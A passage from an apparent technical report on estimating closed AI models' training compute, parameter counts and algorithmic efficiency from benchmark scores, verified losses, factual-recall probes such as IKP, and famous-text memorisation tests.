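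Post-training explains this. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to use far more reinforcement learning productively, which led to "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, though it added only about a hundredth as much compute. These techniques let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute.

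In Epoch AI's example, a model needs $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, the same post-training spending gives equal performance after only $20 million of pretraining, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI cautions that the tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks. The comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5.

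OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, because large-scale reinforcement learning requires a lot of carefully made training material and many experiments, which are slower on bigger models. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and OpenAI was under pressure to release something.

GPT-4.5's compute has to be estimated from hardware because the benchmark approach is in doubt. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the training cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips and that the run lasted 90 to 165 days, drawing partly on satellite imagery of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip and 30 to 50% of peak speed, this comes to between 9 × 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The true range is probably narrower, because the factors are unlikely to have all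 been at their lowest or all at their highest values. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the run directly, since it had better evidence about the cluster and the duration than about the FLOP.

Loss figures published in late 2026 support this account. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining losses of the company's models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. He compared the losses with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports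 these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, so they probably had similar pretraining, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but ranks third in capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical pretraining losses, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

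These comparisons do not show how much compute the reinforcement learning took, and o3 may well have used a lot. An estimate of pretraining compute from the index would still have been wrong, and most of the error would have come from techniques that the older models on the curve did not have.

Restricting the fit to models of similar efficiency was meant to handle such changes, but they don't reach all developers at the same time. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best index score accelerated by 90% around April 2024, about when reasoning models arrived. The blogger nostalgebraist breaks the trend down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and finds that the 2024 acceleration came only from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's progress accelerated by a similar factor of about two only in late 2025, when nostalgebraist suspects large-scale reinforcement learning took effect there. This is one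 commentator's reading of sparse data. If it is right, a curve fitted to all the leading models of 2025 would mix models trained with two different recipes, and no cut-off date would separate them.

The mismatch between scores and compute may be partly temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace it would soon stop being a small share of training compute, and tripling it again would take nearly as much compute as tripling the total. For that reason, Epoch AI expected compute growth to resume and predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. Even so, an outsider would need a new curve relating scores to compute for each mixture of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and developers seldom disclose the mixture.

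### Other ways scores come apart from compute

A reasoning model can also score higher by using more compute on each answer, with no further training. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on its ARC-AGI visual puzzles. The model scored 75.7% in the lower-compute setting and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute per task. The 12-point gap came entirely from the extra compute used to answer, but on a curve with GPQA Diamond's slope it would look like a tenfold difference in training compute. A verified score is therefore much less informative unless we know how many tokens the model was allowed to use per question, and a curve of known models is usable only if evaluators gave them a similar token limit.

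Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes it unclear which compute to count. The smaller model's own training run may use little compute, but training the larger model that supplied its examples took much more. Epoch AI raises the question of whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. The totals with and without it can differ by an order of magnitude, and both can be correct. A score-based estimate will usually be too high for the smaller model's own run and may be closer to the combined figure.

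The effect is likely to be largest for companies that follow the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from them. It counts several ways of learning, including distillation, published techniques, efficiency gains that others have already proven, and theft. All of them lower the compute that a follower needs for a given score, so a curve built on American models would tend to overestimate the compute used in Chinese training runs. The size of the overestimate is hard to work out from a lag in months.

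Training on material that resembles the test has the same effect on a narrower set of scores. Limite 1B, the small mathematics model described earlier, was trained partly on synthetic questions and answers, so a compute estimate from its mathematics scores would probably be far too high. An index that covers many subjects is harder to inflate this way, although developers can target several of its benchmarks at once.

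The method becomes less reliable as scores approach a benchmark's maximum. OpenAI notes that the benchmarks used at the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated around GPT-4. In 2025, xAI reported that Grok 4 scored about 88% on GPQA Diamond. The line from the worked example converts this score to 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 350 times Epoch AI's figure for the model. Fitting a sigmoid would give an even higher estimate, because the curve flattens near the top. Harder benchmarks can distinguish strong models, but very few models with published compute score above zero on them, so there is little data for fitting a curve.

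### Published estimates for closed models

As of late 2026, most public knowledge about the compute of closed models comes from hardware reports and occasional statements by developers. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes a database of more than 3,700 models, updated in November 2026. To find closed models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI used benchmark scores mainly to select candidates. It looked for models that scored at least as well as the weakest of three models known to exceed the threshold (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra). For Chinese developers, it used two leaderboards to find models that beat ones known to fall just short, such as Llama 3 70B. It then estimated each candidate's compute separately, though the developers of several had published too little for a direct estimate.

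This is more modest than estimating total training compute, but the problems above affect it too. For example, a small model trained with heavy reinforcement learning can outscore the original GPT-4 with less than 10²⁵ FLOP of training.

The largest known training run in the July 2026 version of Epoch AI's summary was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The public figure for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a count of 100,000 Nvidia GPUs. It comes from Nvidia's chief executive, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The count can't be converted to FLOP without the type of chip and the length of the run. Even if the chip type were known, the estimate would be five times higher for a 150-day run than for a 30-day run.

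Anthropic has given upper limits on the training compute of some Claude models. In 2025, it told the researcher Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a correction by Mollick that Simon Willison reposted on his blog. In December 2026, the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many took much less, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports. A participant in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) writes that McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

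If so, models that beat Grok 4 took less than a fifth of its compute. Outside estimators had expected them to take more. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, a regular forecaster of model sizes, revised his guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 series. He lowered his estimate of its initial training from 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the work of about 50,000 H100s, to the work of about 25,000 H100s, and his estimate of its active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion. He worked from chip supply and Anthropic's prices, not benchmark scores. The statement names no particular model, so the size of his error is uncertain.

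He revised his figure partly because he now thinks 16-bit arithmetic more likely than the 8-bit arithmetic he originally assumed. Chips perform 8-bit operations at least twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and by his figures 4.4 times as fast on Nvidia's newest generation. Epoch AI does not adjust for precision, so a curve of score against compute treats two runs with equal totals in its database as equal, even if they needed quite different numbers of chips.

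## Estimating parameter counts from factual recall

A model's score on obscure facts can be a much better guide to its parameter count than its reasoning score, which reveals little about size. A model can't work out the founding year of a small town by reasoning, so it has to have stored it. Researchers have used scores on such facts to estimate the total parameter counts of open models, usually to within a factor of three. For the largest closed models, estimates from the same test answers have differed by a factor of about five, mainly because researchers scored wrong answers differently.

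### Why facts take up parameters

If a model stores F facts of b bits each, and one parameter can hold c bits, the model needs at least

N = F × b / c

parameters. For example, a founding year that could be any of about 1,000 years takes about 10 bits. A model with 10 billion parameters that stores 2 bits in each could hold at most 2 billion such years. The real number is far lower, since the model also has to store which town each year belongs to and how to read and write.

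Estimates of c differ. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and a co-author found about 2 bits per parameter for dense models and 1.4 for mixtures of experts, while John Morris and colleagues got 3.6 with another method. A direct calculation of N would therefore be uncertain by a factor of about two, even if someone could list every fact the model knows. The practical approach is to test open models of known size on a sample of facts, fit a curve relating their scores to their sizes, and use it to estimate a closed model's size from its score.

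Reasoning skills don't use up parameters the way facts do. Once a model has learned modular arithmetic, it can solve any number of such problems, and better training can fit the same skill into fewer parameters. A small recent model can therefore match a much larger old one on a reasoning test.

### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

In April 2026, Bojie Li, chief scientist at Pine AI, released Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP), a benchmark for estimating parameter counts from factual recall, and later revised it. It has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. The easiest tier includes a question about the capital of Norway, and the hardest includes one about which country Tadekho Hill is in (Canada). Li had GPT-5 write 401 of the questions, mostly easy ones, and took 557 from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Another 345 ask for a computer scientist's research field and one paper, system,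 institution or colleague connected with that person. The other 97 are mostly hand-written.

Li sorted the questions into tiers by testing six "landmark" models, from a half-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A tier 3 question, for example, is one that the third-smallest landmark answers correctly and the second-smallest doesn't. Tier 7 contains questions that no landmark could answer. Li dropped about 15% of the candidates because a smaller landmark got them right and a larger one got them wrong, which suggested that they were ambiguous.

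Another model marks the answers. In the first version, a correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, to discourage guessing. A model's overall score A is the average of its seven tier scores. Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 89 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

A = 0.147 × log₁₀(N) + 0.132

Here N is in billions, and every tenfold increase in size adds 14.7 percentage points. Solving for N gives

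N = 10^((A − 0.132) / 0.147)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.9%, which gives an estimate of about 9.8 trillion parameters. Li reported 9.7 trillion, presumably from unrounded constants, with a 90% interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. A one-point change in the score changes the estimate by about 17%.

To measure the error, Li left out each open model in turn, refitted the line to the others and used it to predict the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.59, and 88% of the predictions were within a factor of three. But the method estimated 490 billion parameters for Nvidia's Nemotron 70B, and 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. Li suspects that post-training caused the first error and frequent refusals caused the second.

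The estimate for the original GPT-4 was 666 billion parameters, with an interval from 223 billion to 2 trillion. The interval is compatible with Patel and Wong's report of more than a trillion, but OpenAI has confirmed neither figure.

### The check by two independent reviewers

Soon after the release, two researchers reproduced the results with Li's code and found that it replaced every negative tier score with zero, although the paper stated that tier scores could go below zero.

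This floor changed the results a lot because small models guess often. Suppose a small model gets 10 of the 200 questions in a hard tier right and 150 wrong, and refuses the other 40. Its score for the tier is −70%, which would lower its average over seven tiers by 10 points, but the floor counts the tier as zero. The floor raised the scores of small models and made the fitted line flatter. On a flatter line, a given gap in score corresponds to a larger gap in size, so the estimates for the strongest models went up.

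The reviewers also found 131 doubtful questions, mainly hard ones. In 86 questions about computer scientists, at least two researchers with 50 or more citations shared the name. In 45 Wikidata questions, at least three things had the same label. Two hand-written questions also had doubtful answers. One was about the highest peak in Bangladesh, where newer survey data point to a different mountain. The reviewers didn't have time to check every Wikidata question by hand, so more errors may remain.

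They then removed the floor and the doubtful questions and refitted the line. In the new fit, each tenfold increase in size added about 28 points instead of 14.7. The estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. Neither best estimate lies inside the other's interval.

The corrected line wasn't clearly better at estimating the sizes of models whose size is known. Size explained 82% of the variation in scores, down from 92%, and the 90% interval widened from a factor of 3.0 in either direction to 5.7. The estimate for Kimi K2.5, an open Moonshot model with about 1 trillion parameters, improved from 3.1 trillion to 680 billion, but the estimate for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion, worsened from 589 billion to 564 billion. One reader of the check objected that the whole scoring formula is arbitrary, and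 that removing the floor makes the line worse at predicting the sizes of open models.

The reviewers took the figure of 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 as evidence that the method's estimates depend too much on scoring choices. They did not claim that the model is that size.

They also looked at extended reasoning. In Li's first version, it raised the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 2.4 to 5.3 trillion parameters, and Li generally reported the higher figure. Without the floor, the estimates with and without extended reasoning differed by a factor of only 1.2 for Opus 4.6, but still by a factor of 3.9 for xAI's Grok 4.20.

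### Li's reply and the revised version

Li accepted the criticism. He said his AI agents had produced the paper, code, dataset and website in about four days, as a test of the agents, and that nobody had reviewed the work before release. He also listed the estimates from combinations of three choices: a penalty of 0, 0.5 or 1 for wrong answers, a floor or no floor, and a line fitted to all open models or only to mixture-of-experts models. The next table compares the range of his estimates with the other published estimates, in trillions of parameters.

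| Model | First version | Reviewers' correction | Range in Li's reply | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 | 1.9–10.4 | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 1.7–3.6 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8 | 4.7 | 6.4–40.8 | 7.3 |

Gemini's figures are too high in every column, because Li used Gemini to decide which questions belong to tier 6. When he used only the Wikidata questions, one setting produced an estimate of 163 trillion parameters for Gemini.

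Li had chosen his settings by how well the line fitted the open models, but settings with similar fits give very different sizes for closed models. With no penalty, size explained 91% of the variation in scores, and the estimate for GPT-5.5 was 7.6 trillion parameters. With a penalty of 0.5 and no floor, size explained 88%, and the estimate was 3.1 trillion. *Ambiguous Fits* found the same problem with scaling laws. Li concluded that he should have published a range, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

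The revised version, from later in 2026, drops the penalty. A score is the share of questions the model answers correctly, so no tier score can be negative and the floor has no effect. Li also removed 89 questions with shared names or ambiguous labels.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Open models in the fit | 89 | 93 |
| Questions | 1,400 | 1,311 |
| Points per tenfold increase in size | 14.7 | 15.9 |
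| Variation in scores explained by size (R²) | 0.917 | 0.910 |
| Median error when predicting a left-out model | Factor of 1.59 | Factor of 1.48 |
| Within a factor of two | 68.5% | 72% |
| 90% interval, in either direction | Factor of 3.0 | Factor of 3.2 |

Dropping the penalty for wrong answers favours models that guess over models that refuse. At a penalty of 2, the revised data give 1.5 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.7, which refuses often, and 1.3 trillion for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which almost always guesses. With no penalty, the estimates are 538 billion for Opus 4.7 and 2.2 trillion for GPT-4.1. The penalty determines which model looks larger, and fitting to open models cannot establish which penalty is right.

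The estimates for the largest models also extrapolate beyond the data. The largest open model in the fit, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, and only the Kimi models come near it. GPT-5.5, at an estimated 4.7 trillion, would be about three times as large.

### Total and active parameters

In mixture-of-experts models, recall follows the total parameter count more closely than the active count. In the first version, total parameters explained 79% of the variation in scores among 37 such models, and active parameters explained 51%. In the revised version, with 41 models, these figures were 67% and 41%. This makes sense if a model spreads its facts across all its experts, including those it doesn't use for a given token.

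The reviewers think these figures overstate the difference. Most models in the first version had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, a range too narrow for active parameter count to explain much. When they compared errors in predicted size instead, the median error was a factor of 1.69 for active parameters and 1.49 for total.

The distinction between active and total parameters matters when an outsider also knows the compute total C and the token count D. Dividing C by 6D gives the active parameters, and a factual score gives an estimate of the total. Comparing the two would show how sparse the model is. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, eleven designs with the same active parameters, tokens and compute had total parameter counts that differed ninefold. On Li's revised line, a ninefold difference corresponds to about 15 points.

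### Which benchmarks reveal size

Li found that among open models released from late 2023 to April 2026, newer models knew no more obscure facts than older models of the same size. The reviewers refitted the data with separate constants for each developer and each model family, without the landmark models, and with and without the floor, and the finding held every time. An outsider can therefore compare a new model with old ones without correcting for better training methods. This is a major advantage over compute estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, because the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

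In the revised version, Li compared IKP with four public benchmarks, using developers' published scores. The table shows the share of the variation in scores that model size explains, and how many points models of a fixed size gained per month.

| Benchmark | Open models | R² with size | R² of IKP on the same models | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.03 points |
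| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 25 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.99 points |

At two points a month, a model of fixed size would gain 24 points on GPQA Diamond in a year. On Denain's curve of score against compute, that corresponds to a hundredfold increase in training compute. IKP scores rose 0.09 points a month, which would make a model released a year later look about 17% larger than it is.

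The SimpleQA sample of ten models is very small, and developers rarely publish scores for their smallest models, which narrows the range of sizes in the comparison. Still, the order of the benchmarks makes sense, because MMLU mixes recall with reasoning and falls between the factual tests and GPQA Diamond, both in how closely its scores follow model size and in how fast models of a fixed size improve on it.

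### Next words in famous texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) measures recall by giving a model 4 to 24 consecutive words from a famous text and asking for the next word. The test uses no written questions, judge or penalty. It covers 37 famous texts, including *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution, and four obscure texts as a baseline. For each text and each of six passage lengths, the test tries 100 random positions and words the request in five ways, counting the answer as correct if any wording gets the right word. Testing one model takes 123,000 requests.

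A model may fail to recall a fact either because it is small or because its training data left the fact out. Testing recall on famous texts helps separate these causes. Practically every developer trains on copies of *Hamlet*, so differences between models on *Hamlet* should mostly reflect size. To check this, Nikolić ranked the texts by how accurately each model continued them. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.91 on the famous texts and 0.43 on the obscure ones.

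The calculation has two steps. It starts with 444 accuracy figures per model and finds the single weighted combination of them that varies most between models, called z. It then fits a curve to 19 dense open models with between 8 and 405 billion parameters:

N = 41.2 × e^(0.62z)

N is again in billions, and raising z by one multiplies the estimated size by about 1.9. The fit is close (R² = 0.95). When Nikolić left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, all 19 predictions were within a factor of two. That is better than Li's result, but the test was easier, because Li's open models also included mixtures of experts and models with far fewer than 8 billion parameters.

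A second method compares two models directly. For each text, it averages the difference in accuracy over the six lengths, then tests whether one model is ahead on more texts, and by larger margins, than chance would explain. Across all 342 ordered pairs of the dense models, about 90% of its findings that one model was larger were correct, and it detected 87% of the cases where one was larger.

Nikolić treats the results for closed models as lower bounds because these models may be mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each word. The argument is that such a model can't recall more than a dense model with the same total number of parameters. Fine-tuning that makes a model forget text also lowers its apparent size. The published bound is either half the size from the curve or the size of the largest dense model that the target beats in the direct comparison, whichever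 is higher.

The bounds held for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models in the test, but they were often far too low to be useful. The bound for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters, was 111 billion. For WizardLM-2 8x22B, which has 176 billion, it was 151 billion. The curve's original estimate for WizardLM-2 was 302 billion, well above the true total, which counts against the theoretical argument. The bound still held because the safety margin halved that estimate.

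The bounds for 21 closed models included 433 billion for Claude Opus 4.6, 405 billion for Gemini 3 Flash and 111 billion for GPT-5.4. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also got 111 billion, and Nikolić suggests that OpenAI may have stopped making its models larger. The data hardly support this, because the bound in all three cases is the size of Command A, a dense Cohere model in the reference set. The next larger reference models have 124 billion and 405 billion parameters, so models of quite different sizes could get the same bound. A lower bound also doesn't rule out a larger model.

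### Comparing the two methods

Most of the lower bounds in Nikolić are below the IKP estimates for the same models, so they don't conflict. The bound for Claude Opus 4.6 is 433 billion parameters, while Li's original estimate is 5.3 trillion and the reviewers' corrected estimate is 1.4 trillion. Claude Sonnet 4 is an exception, with a bound of 405 billion but a revised IKP score that corresponds to only about 49 billion, probably because the model refused many of the questions.

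The methods also give conflicting trends over time. Li's first version gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku 158 billion parameters and its successor, Haiku 4.5, only 65 billion, while the famous-text bounds rose from 35 to 49 billion. Nikolić and Li both attribute the apparent fall to stricter refusals. Models rarely have a reason to refuse to continue *Alice in Wonderland*, so refusals should affect the famous-text test less.

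Nikolić also reports a tenfold gap on "GPT Mini", with a bound of 12 billion parameters against Li's 137 billion. The two figures seem to be for different models. The 137 billion is the bottom of Li's interval for GPT-5 Mini, while the 12 billion is for GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5.4 Mini.

The famous-text test works only on models whose extended reasoning users can turn off, which excludes Google's Gemini Pro and OpenAI's o-series. IKP can test those models, but its scores then depend on a judge and on the scoring rule. Estimates from price and speed avoid these problems because they don't use test answers.

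### What a verified factual score would reveal

An inspector who releases a score on a factual benchmark also releases an estimate of the model's size, even if the test was meant to measure something else, such as how often the model makes things up. Suppose the inspector reports 60% on the revised IKP. The line gives

N = 10^((0.60 − 0.242) / 0.159) ≈ 180 billion parameters

with a 90% interval from about 56 to 570 billion. If the inspector also reports a compute total of 10²⁵ FLOP and the model is dense, dividing by 6N gives about 9 trillion training tokens, with a range from 3 to 30 trillion. A GPQA Diamond score with the same compute total would leave parameters and tokens almost as hard to separate as before.

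Refusals are the main source of error. On the revised benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%. In tier 5, Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions and 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. If we took the scores at face value, we would estimate that Sonnet 4 is about 22 times smaller than 3.7 Sonnet. Li thinks that refusals explain most of the gap, although nobody can confirm from the answers alone that Sonnet 4 still knows the facts. If an inspector published separate counts of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals, an outsider could spot such a case and make a better size estimate. A developer who wants to keep its model's size secret would therefore prefer a single score.

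Search tools cause the opposite error, because a model that looks up answers online can score well without having stored them, leading an outsider to overestimate its size. Li takes the low scores in tier 7, where no model got more than about 28%, as a sign that the models he tested were not searching. A zero-knowledge proof would remove this doubt by showing that the committed weights produced the answers. The proven score would therefore be a better guide to size than one measured through an ordinary service, where the developer might add search or switch models.

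Developers can also change what a model recalls. Nikolić assumes that they don't try to hide a model's size, and notes that a model trained to forget famous texts would look smaller than it is. Ordinary commercial choices could have a similar effect. If developers put less effort into teaching models rare facts and more into synthetic data and reinforcement learning, a line fitted to older models would underestimate the size of newer ones.

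Individual answers, especially wrong ones, reveal more than the score does. Li took the questions in tiers 5 and 6 that two models both got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did so 56% of the time, which suggests they share weights. For unrelated models the median was zero, and for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 the rate was below 10%, which suggests OpenAI retrained the model between the two releases. Most of these comparisons use no more than a few dozen questions, so they are weak evidence about any one pair. But an inspector who published the models' answers to every question could reveal whether a developer had done a new pretraining run.

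The same reasoning applies to a verified loss. Under the zkLLMPoT protocol, the auditor chooses the test text after the developer has committed to its weights. If the auditor chose *Hamlet*, the loss would measure how well the model has memorised *Hamlet* and would probably follow total parameters more closely than the loss on new text does. The auditor already knows the architecture, but anyone else who saw the loss might learn something about the model's size. Nikolić counted correct words because companies rarely let users see the probabilities needed to calculate a loss. To estimate size from the loss instead, an outsider would first have to measure the loss of open models on the same text and fit a new curve.

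## Estimating algorithmic efficiency from compute and performance together

A verified loss or score on its own gives an estimate of how large a training run was. If the inspector also releases the run's compute total, nobody has to estimate it, and the two numbers together show how efficiently the developer trained. The usual way to express this is the compute multiplier, which is how many times less compute the developer needed than a stated baseline to reach the same performance:

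M = (compute the baseline needs for that loss or score) / (compute the developer used)

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines one model as more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with less training or inference compute. A developer with an efficiency multiplier of 3 can reach the same performance with $100 million of compute as the baseline method would with $300 million. This multiplier measures the developer's algorithmic lead over the baseline. Estimating it requires both compute and loss, since an efficient run and a wasteful one can have the same compute total or the same loss.

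The compute figure has to come from chip records, a proof, or the model's size and token count, because estimating compute from a score would give every developer an efficiency multiplier of about 1.

### A loss of 1.90 for 5 × 10²³ FLOP

Suppose an inspector confirms that a dense model reached a final loss of 1.90 and that its pretraining took 5 × 10²³ FLOP. An outsider can take as the baseline the cheapest run that Hoffmann's law allows at that loss. With the printed constants, the steps are:

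1. Subtract E (1.69) from the loss, which leaves a reducible loss of 0.21.
2. Split this at the least-compute point into a size term of 0.095 and a data term of 0.115.
3. Solve the two terms for 48 billion parameters and 4.9 trillion tokens.
4. Calculate 6 × N × D, which comes to 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
5. Divide by the 5 × 10²³ FLOP that the developer used. The multiplier is 2.8.

The other versions of the constants give different answers, and so does a small error in the loss.

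| | Printed constants | Unrounded constants | Refit in *Chinchilla Scaling* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss | 0.210 | 0.207 | 0.083 |
| Baseline parameters | 48 billion | 52 billion | 457 billion |
| Baseline tokens | 4.9 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 7.7 trillion |
| Baseline compute (FLOP) | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Multiplier | 2.8 | 2.0 | 42 |
| Multiplier if the loss is 1.89 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 87 |
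| Multiplier if the loss is 1.91 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 22 |

So with the same two verified numbers, the developer looks either two to three times or about forty times as efficient as DeepMind in 2022, depending only on the baseline. If the inspector's compute total were 10% too high, the multiplier would be only about 10% too low.

Chinchilla is the kind of run the baseline describes, so its efficiency multiplier should be 1. Its compute and predicted loss instead give 0.8 with the published constants, which were used to predict that loss, and 4.6 with the refitted ones. An outsider who combined one team's loss with another team's scaling law in this way would infer a nearly fivefold efficiency advantage where none existed. A multiplier of 2.8 or even 10 from another team's law is therefore weak evidence that the developer had better algorithms than DeepMind.

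The multiplier also underestimates some developers' efficiency. The baseline is the run that reaches a given loss with the least compute, but a developer that expects heavy use will train a smaller model for longer. In an example from Sardana and colleagues, that choice raises training compute by about 29%, which would lower a multiplier of 3 to 2.3 even though the developer is no less skilled. Including compute from stages that don't affect the measured loss also lowers the multiplier. If a third of a verified compute total went to reinforcement learning and the loss reflects only pretraining, dividing by the whole total makes the multiplier a third too low.

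### Comparing two inspected developers

If an inspector has checked two developers on the same text and they reached the same loss, the baseline cancels:

M₁ / M₂ = C₂ / C₁

Suppose a rival also reaches 1.90 but uses 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rival's multiplier is 0.9 with the printed constants and 14 with the refit, but in both cases the original developer's multiplier is three times as high. That factor of three is the ratio of the two compute totals, so calculating it doesn't require a scaling law.

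Two losses rarely match exactly. If the rival's loss were 1.92, a scaling law would be needed to estimate the compute required to close the remaining gap of 0.02 nats. The rival would need 1.8 times its compute to reach 1.90 by the printed constants and 3.4 times by the refit, so the original developer's efficiency lead would be a factor of 5.4 or 10. The two laws would still disagree, but by a factor of about two instead of fifteen, because each extrapolates over only a small difference in loss.

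The reliability of the comparison depends on how closely the two developers' measurements match. If the developers use different tokenizers, the inspector should compare loss per character. Both compute totals must cover the same stages of training. A developer that trained on a lot of text resembling the test would reach a lower loss for the same compute, so the ratio would partly measure that resemblance. An inspector could check for this by testing both models on several kinds of text to see whether the ratio stays about the same.

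The same division works for models with equal benchmark scores, but the result is noisier. On GPQA Diamond, the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points if the errors are independent, and 5 points correspond to a factor of 2.6 in compute on Denain's trend. A threefold lead in efficiency would be hard to distinguish from chance on this test alone.

According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, OpenAI's GPT-5 performed similarly to xAI's Grok 4 with about a fifth of the training compute. GPT-5's capability was slightly higher (2.65 against 2.51 on the paper's original scale). At the paper's average slope of 0.168 units of capability per e-fold of compute, that gap corresponds to another factor of 2.3 in compute, for a total efficiency lead of about 11 times. Neither developer has published a verified compute total, so the factor of five comes from outside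 estimates.

The lead also depends on which performance measure the inspector uses, even when one team controls everything else. In *The Count*, Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026) trained models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters with and without an added table of word-sequence counts, and fitted Hoffmann's formula separately to each kind. They calculated that the standard models would need 46 to 89% more compute (a multiplier of 1.46 to 1.89) to match the models with the table on general text loss, but only 6 to 56% more (1.06 to 1.56) to match them on loss on the answers to a set of tasks.

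### Estimates for many developers at once

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) computes multipliers for groups of developers from public compute and scores, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It calculates each model's training compute as 6ND and fits a regression in which the log-odds of the MMLU-Pro score, ln(s/(1 − s)), depend on compute, release period and developer.

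A tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. If a model's log-odds are Δ above what the regression predicts for its compute, its multiplier is

M = 10^(Δ/0.79)

For example, a model that scores 60% where the regression predicts 50% has a Δ of 0.41 and a multiplier of about 3.3. A one-point error in a score near 50% changes the multiplier by about 12%, so measurement noise matters less here than the choice of baseline.

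This study measures efficiency relative to the average small developer. It estimates that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was 2.3 times as efficient and Microsoft 60.5 times. Microsoft's figure probably depends heavily on its training data. Its Phi models were trained partly on synthetic text, and 6ND leaves out the compute that other models used to produce that text.

Models from the same developer also varied widely in efficiency. After the regression accounted for compute, release period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was still 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, the ratio was 186. An inspector who verifies one model therefore learns only that model's efficiency, and the developer's other models could be far more or less efficient. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best-scoring model at the end of the period, was less compute-efficient relative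 to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's.

Mertens and colleagues also found that compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. The efficiency multiplier can still matter, because the compute of the top models grew by a factor of almost 5,000 over the period, which would have outweighed any plausible lead in efficiency. Two frontier developers with similar budgets could differ mainly in efficiency.

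### DeepSeek-V3

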